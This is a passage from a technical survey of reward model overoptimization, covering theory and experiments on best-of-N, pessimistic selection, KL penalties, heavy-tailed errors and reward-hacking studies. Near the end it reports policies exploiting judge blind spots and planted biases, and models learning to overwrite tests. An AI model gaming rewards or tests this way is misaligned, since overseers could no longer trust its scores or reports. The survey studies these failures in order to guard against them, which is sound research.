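This shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the lower bound for all methods shrinks as $\varepsilon$. For a typical error of 0.001, these rates give 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors. A better analysis cannot close this gap, because Theorem 3.2 shows that for any $N$ a developer fixes in advance, there is a case with low average coverage in which best-of-N loses an amount of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

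Best-of-N does better if both the average density ratio of $\pi^\ast$ and the largest, written $C_\infty$, are small. Setting $N$ to about $C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ then gives a regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}$, which nearly matches the lower bound. In the three-response example, a policy that always returns B has only one density ratio, so $C$ and $C_\infty$ both equal 2.5. With all unspecified constants set to 1, this rule gives $N = 9$, close to the best value of 10. The general rule gives $N = 42$, where the average true reward is still 0.67. But for full-length texts, the largest density ratio can be exponentially larger than the average.

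### Separating caution from the number of draws

In best-of-N, a larger $N$ finds better responses but also loosens the only restraint on the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore designed InferenceTimePessimism, which has a separate parameter $\beta$ for restraint. It aims for the policy with the highest average learned reward after subtracting $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution is

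$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y),\qquad w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's weight rises linearly with its score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The algorithm approximates this policy as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average weight of these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
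3. Go through a batch of $N$ draws and accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M = (R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$ is the largest possible weight. The theory uses a fresh batch, but the experiments reused the first one.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, the theoretical version returns one more draw from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the experimental version uses best-of-N.

In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.02$, the cutoff is about 0.65. A gets a weight of 0, B gets 2.46 and C gets 17.5. With many draws, the algorithm returns B 98.3% of the time and C 1.7% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.69, compared with 0.26 for best-of-N with 1,000 draws.

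If $N$ is at least of order $R_{\max}/\beta$, apart from a logarithmic factor, Theorem 4.1 bounds the regret, up to a constant, by

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term accounts for regret from too much caution, and the third for regret from too little. Setting $\beta=\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$ makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example, this gives $\beta = 0.02$, each term is 0.05, and the actual regret compared with always returning B is 0.012. In practice a developer knows neither $C$ nor $\varepsilon$ for a given prompt and has to tune $\beta$.

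The linear weights also keep the number of draws small. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the method needs on the order of 10 draws, while rejection sampling from the KL-penalized policy could need about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. However, Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about $1/\varepsilon$ draws to reach the better rate, while tuned best-of-N needs about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ to reach its weaker one. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is roughly 1,000 draws compared with 100.

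They call the method scaling-monotonic because its bound holds for every sufficiently large $N$. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a method as scaling-monotonic if its regret falls below any chosen level once $N is large enough and the reward error is small enough. Despite the name, this doesn't require every increase in $N$ to help. Best-of-N doesn't meet the definition because, for any fixed reward error above 0, the samples can include a response like C when $N$ is large enough.

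Di and colleagues propose another remedy for tasks where responses repeat, such as mathematics problems with short final answers. Their method discards answers that appear too rarely among the $N$ samples, then submits the $k$ highest-scoring answers that remain. A minimum frequency of 1% would nearly always exclude answer C when $N$ is large. If only the best of the submitted answers counts, the regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2/k}$ plus the reward model's error on the correct answer. They prove that this regret is optimal. The method is of little use for long free text, where almost no response appears twice.

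### Experiments with cautious selection

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism with several language models and four public reward models. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with a single response. Both methods could draw up to 8,192 responses.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
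|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism prevented the losses with OASST, the smallest reward model, but it lost about 10 points with ArmoRM on Mistral-7B's responses. On one GSM8K prompt, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest for a correct one. With such a reward model, a large $N$ is safe and pessimism only hurts performance.

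The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ for each setting but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-N. When $N$ was also tuned, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, whose answers are either right or wrong. A policy that returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, has the same density ratio for every correct answer. The largest and average ratios are then equal, so tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal. A small test on open-ended chat prompts was too noisy to show which method was better, so the experiments don't establish the advantage that the theory predicts for graded rewards.

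Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it restrains all unlikely responses, including good ones. They instead lower each response's score according to how unusual its internal features in the reward model are. To measure this, they train a small network to reproduce those features on ordinary responses, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the responses and OASST scored them. They trained the small network only on GSM8K responses. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$.

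| Task | Learned reward only | Prediction error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Choosing the most ordinary response and ignoring the learned reward worked best on two of the three tasks. On GSM8K, it worked nearly as well as combining the two criteria. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding odd responses, and OASST's reward scores added little or did harm. A stronger reward model's scores could help more.

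*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautious it is on each prompt based on the distribution of scores near the top. Its analysis favors behavior close to best-of-N when high scores are rare, and more caution when many responses score near the maximum. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the top ones are mistaken. If C's true reward were 1 instead of 0, the distribution of learned rewards would be the same, yet the best choice would change from avoiding C to always returning it.

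### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block instead assume a low ranking error $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$, the rate at which the learned and true rewards order two reference responses differently. They also measure success by the win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, counting ties as half a win, so regret is how far a policy's win rate falls below that of $\pi^\ast$.

Their measure of coverage is the excess probability that $\pi^\ast$ gives to responses beyond $M$ times their reference probability:

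$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y\max\{0,\ \pi^\ast(y)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\}.$$

A few responses with enormous density ratios matter little here if $\pi^\ast$ rarely returns them. The proof of Theorem 3 shows that, for any $M\ge1$, the regret of best-of-N is at most

$$\mathcal{E}_M+(M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\tfrac12e^{-N/M}.$$

The proof again uses an imaginary selector, which this time imitates a version of $\pi^\ast$ with density ratios capped at $M$. The first term is the loss from the cap, and the last is the chance of failing to imitate the capped policy with $N$ draws. The middle term covers ranking mistakes. A mistake on one pair changes the win rate by at most that pair's probability, so a density ratio of at most $N$ multiplies the ranking error by at most $N$.

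In the three-response example, always returning B wins 80% of the time. With $M = 2.51$ and $N = 12$, the formula guarantees that best-of-N's win rate is within 3.3 percentage points of that. Its actual win rate is 79%, about 1.1 points below that of always returning B.

Theorem 4 shows that no other selection method can do much better in the worst case. The proof uses a constant learned reward and a small set of excellent responses. A constant reward gives no information about which responses are excellent, so for any selection method there is some such set that it rarely picks from, while $\pi^\ast$ favors that set by a factor of $M$. The resulting regret is at least a fixed fraction of the smallest value of $M\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\mathcal{E}_M$ over all $M$. Best-of-N with the right $N$ matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The number of draws is also close to the minimum,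 because matching a policy with density ratios of $M$ can require about $M$ draws even with a perfect reward model.

Too large an $N$ still causes overoptimization. In the example, the win rate is 79% at $N = 10$, 72% at $N = 100$ and 29% at $N = 1{,}000$. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw $N$ responses and return a random one from the top $N/M$ by learned reward, rounding up. By Theorem 5, the regret is then at most of order

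$$\mathcal{E}_M+M\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\frac1N,$$

so for a fixed $M$, more draws only improve the guarantee. With $M = 10$, this method returns C about 1% of the time at $N = 10$, 100 or 1,000, and its win rate stays at 79%. It still depends on a good choice of $M$. With $M = 1{,}000$ and a very large $N$, it would return C almost every time.

The method is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism because it needs no cutoff calculation or rejection sampling. Proposition 2 also shows that its win-rate regret can be smaller by any factor, even when both methods use their best settings. Linear weights depend on the size of the scores, and a low ranking error does not limit that size.

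These results extend to a win rate against another model, such as GPT-4, but the bounds then grow with the largest density ratio of that model to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This ratio is probably enormous for long texts, so the extension may have little practical use.

### Matching the error measure to the goal

The two papers' theorems are compatible because they concern different goals under different assumptions. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 100 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1. A method that always returns the best of the ordinary responses wins about 99.9% of the time. Finding the exceptional response would add less than 0.1 percentage points to its win rate but about 99 to its average true reward. The hard cases behind Huang and colleagues' lower bounds depend on rare, valuable responses like this one, which barely affect the win rate.

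The cost of overoptimization also grows differently. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for best-of-N with average coverage $C$ are

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C}{N}+N\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}.$$

The best $N$ gives $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$ for average reward and $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}}$ for win rate. The win-rate result has the same form as the lower bound $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ for average reward, with the ranking error in place of the mean squared error.

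Part of this difference comes simply from how error is measured. If the density ratio is at most $N$, the average absolute error also grows by at most a factor of $N$. In the three-response example, every error is either 0 or 1, so the average absolute error equals the mean squared error, 0.001. At $N = 10$, the bound on the average error of the returned responses is 0.01 using absolute error, which is almost exactly the true value, and 0.1 using squared error. Tuned best-of-N can therefore approach the optimal rate for average reward too when the reward model is exactly right on most responses and badly wrong on a few.

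If every response is either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, so raising accuracy by 2 points raises the win rate by 1 point. With graded rewards, neither paper's assumption guarantees the other paper's goal. A low ranking error doesn't limit the loss in average reward, as explained earlier, and a low squared error doesn't ensure a good win rate. Suppose two equally likely responses have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, and the reward model swaps them. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but best-of-N with a large $N$ nearly always returns the worse response and wins 25% of the time.

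Win rate suits a developer who cares how often users prefer the new response, provided no single failure would be very harmful. It is a poor goal when rare failures are serious. If C's true reward were −1,000, best-of-N with $N = 10$ would still have a win rate of 79%, but its average true reward would be −9.3.

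## How a policy can be bad when the reward error is low

The coverage bounds of the last two sections are useful only if the policy stays close to the labeling distribution. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study what low reward error guarantees when nothing else keeps the policy close to that distribution. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on its training distribution but its optimal policy has large regret.

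### Safe data distributions

Their definitions cover tasks with many steps, where the data consist of states and actions. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. A reward model has error at most $\varepsilon$ on a data distribution $D$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(x,y)-r^\ast(x,y)|}{\operatorname{range} r^\ast}\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

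where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. They also rescale regret, so that the best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1, and leave any KL penalty out of it.

A distribution $D$ is safe for $\varepsilon$ and $L$ if, for every reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$, all of the model's optimal policies have regret below $L$. A single reward model that fails this condition makes $D$ unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model.

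In the three-response example, the reward model's error is $0.001\times1/0.7$, or about 0.0014. Without a KL penalty, its optimal policy always returns C, which has a regret of 1.

Theorem 3.1 is positive. If $D$ gives every state-action pair some probability, then for any $L$ above 0 there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make $D$ safe, because a small enough average error forces a small error on every pair. Proposition 3.2 gives a sufficient value:

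$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J}{\operatorname{range}r^\ast}\cdot\min_{x,y}D(x,y)\cdot L.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\operatorname{range}J$ is the gap in total true reward between the best and worst policies. The allowed error is proportional to the probability of the rarest pair in the data.

The three-response example has one step and one prompt, so $\gamma=0$ and the two ranges are equal. For $L=0.1$, the formula requires $\varepsilon$ below $0.001\times0.1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.00007. By the earlier maximum-likelihood bound, guaranteeing an error this small would take roughly 200 billion comparisons with a million reward functions and rewards between 0 and 1.

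That limit is lower than this example requires. Always returning C becomes optimal only if the reward model scores C at 0.7 or more, which means an error of at least 0.001. But the formula has to work for every problem with the same smallest probability. If the true rewards of A and C were 0 and 0.63, overrating C by 0.07 would make a policy with a regret of 0.1 optimal. The exact limit would then be 0.0001, only $\sqrt2$ times the value from the formula. Fluri and colleagues prove that the formula can't be improved by more than this factor in general.

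The condition cannot be met in practice for real text. The rarest 50-token text has a probability of $10^{-235}$ or less, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $10^{-236}$.

They also prove that training with a penalty such as KL divergence produces a policy with lower regret than the reference policy if the error is small enough and the reference policy wasn't already optimal for the penalized objective. In the example, the reference policy's regret is 0.17. The required error can again be impractically small.

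### Bad policies that the data barely cover

According to Proposition 3.3, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the responses it can give have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$. The proof uses a reward model that gives those responses the highest reward and agrees with the true reward everywhere else. This model's error is below $\varepsilon$, yet the bad policy is optimal for it. In the three-response example, the policy that always returns C makes the distribution unsafe for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.001.

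Better data can't always fix this. Suppose there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies (100 when $\varepsilon=0.01$), and no two of them give the same response. Their shares of $D$ can't add up to more than 1, so at least one has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. By Corollary 3.4, every data distribution is then unsafe.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as different languages or a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will be rare in any set of comparisons the developer collects, and the reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no increase in its average error.

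The example needs one more assumption, because regret averages over prompts. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and the range of rewards is the same for every prompt, a policy that gives the worst answer to every dangerous prompt and the best answer to the rest has a regret of only 0.01. To count that policy as bad, the developer has to choose a very small $L$ or give harmful answers a much lower reward than ordinary mistakes.

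For training without a penalty, Theorem 3.5 shows that a distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. In the three-response example with $L=0.1$, these require C to have a probability above $\varepsilon$ and A and B each to have a probability above $3.5\varepsilon$. A and B need higher probabilities because a reward model that misjudges either of them by only 0.2 can make A look as good as B. The distribution that allows the most error draws C 12.5% of the time and A and B 43.75% each. It raises the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.125, and above that no distribution is safe. The developer would have to know the true rewards to find this distribution, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their inequalities have this limitation in general.

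### The same failure under a KL penalty

A policy trained with a KL penalty can also be bad when the reward error is low. Theorem 6.1 considers a reference policy that gives every response some probability but, for each prompt, gives at least one bad response a very low probability. If the bad responses are rare enough, comparisons sampled from the reference policy are unsafe for RLHF, meaning that a reward model can predict labelers' choices accurately on average while the policy that maximizes its score minus the KL penalty has a regret of at least $L$. In the three-response example with $L=0.1$, a response counts as bad if its true reward is below 0.63.

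The table applies the exact solution for the KL-penalized policy to the example.

| Policy | C's share | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Regret | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 4% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 50% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

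C's learned reward is 0.3 higher than B's, so training multiplies the odds of C against B by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. This factor is 4.5 at $\beta=0.2$, 20 at $\beta=0.1$ and 403 at $\beta=0.05$. The reference policy returns B 399 times as often as C, so the two become about equally likely at $\beta=0.05$.

When $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the average true reward rises even though C becomes more than five times as common, so a developer who tracked only the average would see an improvement. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in robotics, where a visual reward model had good overall metrics but failed on the cases that optimization made more common.

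A strong penalty is enough in this example only because C's score is no higher than 1. Fluri and colleagues allow scores of any size. If the reward model scored C at 10, the policy would return C 92% of the time even at $\beta=1$. The difference would be hard to detect with held-out comparisons, because C is so rare that the average error in preference probability can't exceed 0.2 percentage points. With the score capped at 1, the policy would return C 0.15% of the time. This is why the positive results for reinforcement learning assumed bounded rewards.

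### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study unbounded scores directly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

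which means that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. It does this by moving a small probability onto extremely high rewards. For example, raising the chance of a reward above $t$ to $10/t$ adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table gives the resulting KL divergence.

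| Chance of a reward above $x$ under the reference policy | KL cost at $t=1{,}000$ | KL cost at $t=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

When the learned reward has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain in average learned reward with less KL divergence from the reference policy by favoring rarer and more extreme rewards. With the light tail, the KL divergence needed is about the same however extreme those rewards are. If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy can have an enormous learned reward and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. The formula for the KL-penalized policy is also undefined in the heavy-tailed case, because the average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ under the reference policy is infinite for every $\beta$.

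If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This result depends on independence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward is normally distributed, and the reward model is exact except where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it adds large but unbiased normal noise. Nearly all very high scores then come from the noisy region, so the true reward of the top-scoring responses can't grow without limit. The paper says the average true reward of these responses approaches 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.

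Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found some, but these were so improbable that returning the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13, and it would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search couldn't cover all possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

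In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the reward tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, using a stronger reward model as a proxy for the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising.

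The transformation preserves the order of all responses, so pairwise accuracy would give no warning of this failure.

Heavy tails can make a policy fail, but they aren't necessary, since the policy in the three-response example fails with rewards between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had seen overoptimization even though open reward models look light-tailed. They suggest that errors depend on the true reward, since optimizing a policy for high errors may also produce features that people dislike.

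### Early experiments with a known true reward

To observe overoptimization, researchers need to know the true reward of many responses, which is expensive to get from people. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the small models and scored the results with the gold model.

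Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The change in gold reward closely followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-N},\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted for each setting and method. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$.

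Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent noise can't explain the decline. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, any gain in learned reward would come with a gain in gold reward half as large, on average.

Larger and better-trained reward models gave higher peaks. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or a bigger model. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, all the reward models did little better than chance.

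In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It did not give a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, though the paper warns that this could depend on the training settings. The paper also notes that its design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

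### Measurements on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the value of $N$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward.

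This peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ each explained 99% of the variation, so the exact shape is uncertain. The peaks are also a best case, because finding the right $N$ required the gold reward.

They explain the pattern with a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, $K$ is the policy's KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

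$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit. More data raises it, but slowly.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Their two reward models, one from each family, each ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward. After 600 steps, they calculated how much of the rise in learned reward had no matching rise in true reward. They also asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and towns.

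| Policy | Reward model | Gain not matched by true reward | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Before this training, the Qwen policy left 10% of the factual questions unanswered and invented details in 83% of the other cases. The figures for the Llama policy were 21% and 95%. The two reward models had the same accuracy but opposite effects on the policies. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, so policies trained on it answered nearly everything. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, so policies trained on it often explained how to look up a fact instead of giving it. The training prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable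 questions, so a held-out test on similar prompts would barely measure either fault.

The true reward mostly leveled off instead of collapsing. It never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations from its peak, and the fall was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. In one run, the share of the learned reward's gain that the true reward did not match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Independent normal noise would have kept that share constant, so the policy was moving towards the reward model's particular errors.

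Lower error on the training distribution reduced the unmatched share. For best-of-N with 64 samples, the share averaged 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

Other recent experiments had sharper declines. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a language model grading answers against a checklist. The score on a separate, harder benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model predicted an expert model's numerical scores, and policies overoptimized it within 200 steps, even after the developers had updated it.

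### How often training finds the worst errors

Fluri and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results, which is that their definition lets an adversary choose any reward model with low enough error, whereas ordinary training doesn't look for the most harmful one. Deep learning often does much better than worst-case theory guarantees, and they leave open how much of the failure seen in practice comes from the cases they analyze.

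Nothing in reward model training is designed to place a large error on a rare harmful response, but policy training does search for responses with high scores. Whether the policy turns out bad in practice therefore depends on which errors the reward model has and whether policy training encounters them.

A policy can learn from an overrated response only after sampling it. Each run by Wang and colleagues sampled about 307,000 responses. A response whose probability stayed at one in a million throughout such a run would have a 26% chance of appearing at least once, and one that stayed at one in a billion would almost never appear. The theorems assume a policy that is exactly optimal for the learned reward, so they include errors on responses that no feasible training run would sample.

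A policy can reach a rare kind of response gradually. In one of the pairings Wang and colleagues tested, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Very long responses may have been rare at first, but rewarding slightly longer ones, which were not rare, made still longer ones more likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly from answer checkers and language model judges rather than preference models. It concludes that the damage depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the policy can find and repeat the mistake. In one experiment it covers, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on a random 40% of questions, and final accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6%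 to 0.6%. When a similar error gave the reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

The experiments they review also show how much the outcome varies between runs and models:

- **A judge with blind spots.** Li, Wu and Liu trained policies on mathematics questions with a language model as the judge. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.
- **Planted biases.** Wang, Hao and colleagues gave judges eight known biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.
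- **Tests the policy could overwrite.** Khalifa and colleagues found that two of eight models learned to cheat this way from reinforcement learning alone.
- **Incomplete software tests.** In an experiment by Zhang, wrongly accepted programs raised the training reward but did not become more common over 800 steps.

Wang, Du and colleagues found a similar contrast in their preference-based rewards. Neither of their reward models penalized a policy or gave it extra reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and this behavior didn't increase during training. Policies did invent more details when the reward model rewarded them for it.

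These counts can't give a general failure rate, because researchers often plant the errors or choose settings where they expect exploitation. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Wang, Du and colleagues tested only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Even for a fixed reward model and training recipe, ten independent runs without a collapse rule out only collapse rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

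## Guarding against reward errors as the policy changes

When a policy starts producing responses unlike those in the labeled data, a developer can discount rewards that the data barely support or collect labels on the new responses. Discounting requires no new labels, but it also penalizes good responses that are rare in the data. Collecting labels restores the in-distribution guarantee only for the kinds of responses that people have compared.

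### Cautious reward estimates

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a greedy policy, which always returns the top-scoring response, can perform poorly even when the reward is fitted accurately. If the true reward is linear in fixed features, as they assume, the maximum-likelihood reward's average error over compared pairs goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows. Yet in one case with four responses, the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

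The three-response example shows how this can happen. Among 500 comparisons, C appears against another response exactly once with probability 37%, and it wins that comparison 36% of the time. When it wins, nothing else in the data constrains its score, so maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed, and the greedy policy always returns C. This happens in about 13% of data sets and lowers true reward by 0.7, so the average loss is at least 0.09. If C were ten times rarer and the data set ten times larger, the loss would be the same, but C's contribution to the mean squared error would be ten times smaller.

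Pessimism judges a policy by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues score a policy by

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-b\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of fitted weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and $v$ is a baseline, which is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the features differed within the compared pairs, so the last term is large for a policy whose features differ from the baseline in ways that labelers rarely compared. The factor $b$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

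The developer can take the reference policy as the baseline and subtract two standard errors from each estimated gain to get a cautious estimate. With 500 comparisons, the estimated gain from always returning B is about 0.12 with a standard error of 0.08, so the cautious estimate is −0.04 and the developer keeps the reference policy. C's estimated gain is at most 0.42, but its standard error is about 2 after a single comparison, so its cautious estimate is near −3.6. With 5,000 comparisons, the cautious estimate for B rises to 0.07 and the developer switches to B. At 500 comparisons, keeping the reference policy has a regret of 0.12, compared with 0.7 for a greedy policy that returns C.

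In the four-response case, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their general bound by more than a constant factor when the data cover the best policy.

Zhan and colleagues extended pessimism to general reward classes. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a set distance of the maximum. Call this set $\mathcal{R}_\zeta$. The algorithm returns

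$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\zeta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]\Big).$$

Its regret against a target policy depends on how well the data cover that target, not every policy that training might produce. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the target's largest density ratio. In the three-response example, this ratio is 2.5 for always returning B. A guarantee covering every policy would have to use a ratio of 1,000 and would need about 400 times as many comparisons. If the baseline is the policy that supplied the data, the resulting policy is also, with high probability, at least as good as the baseline.

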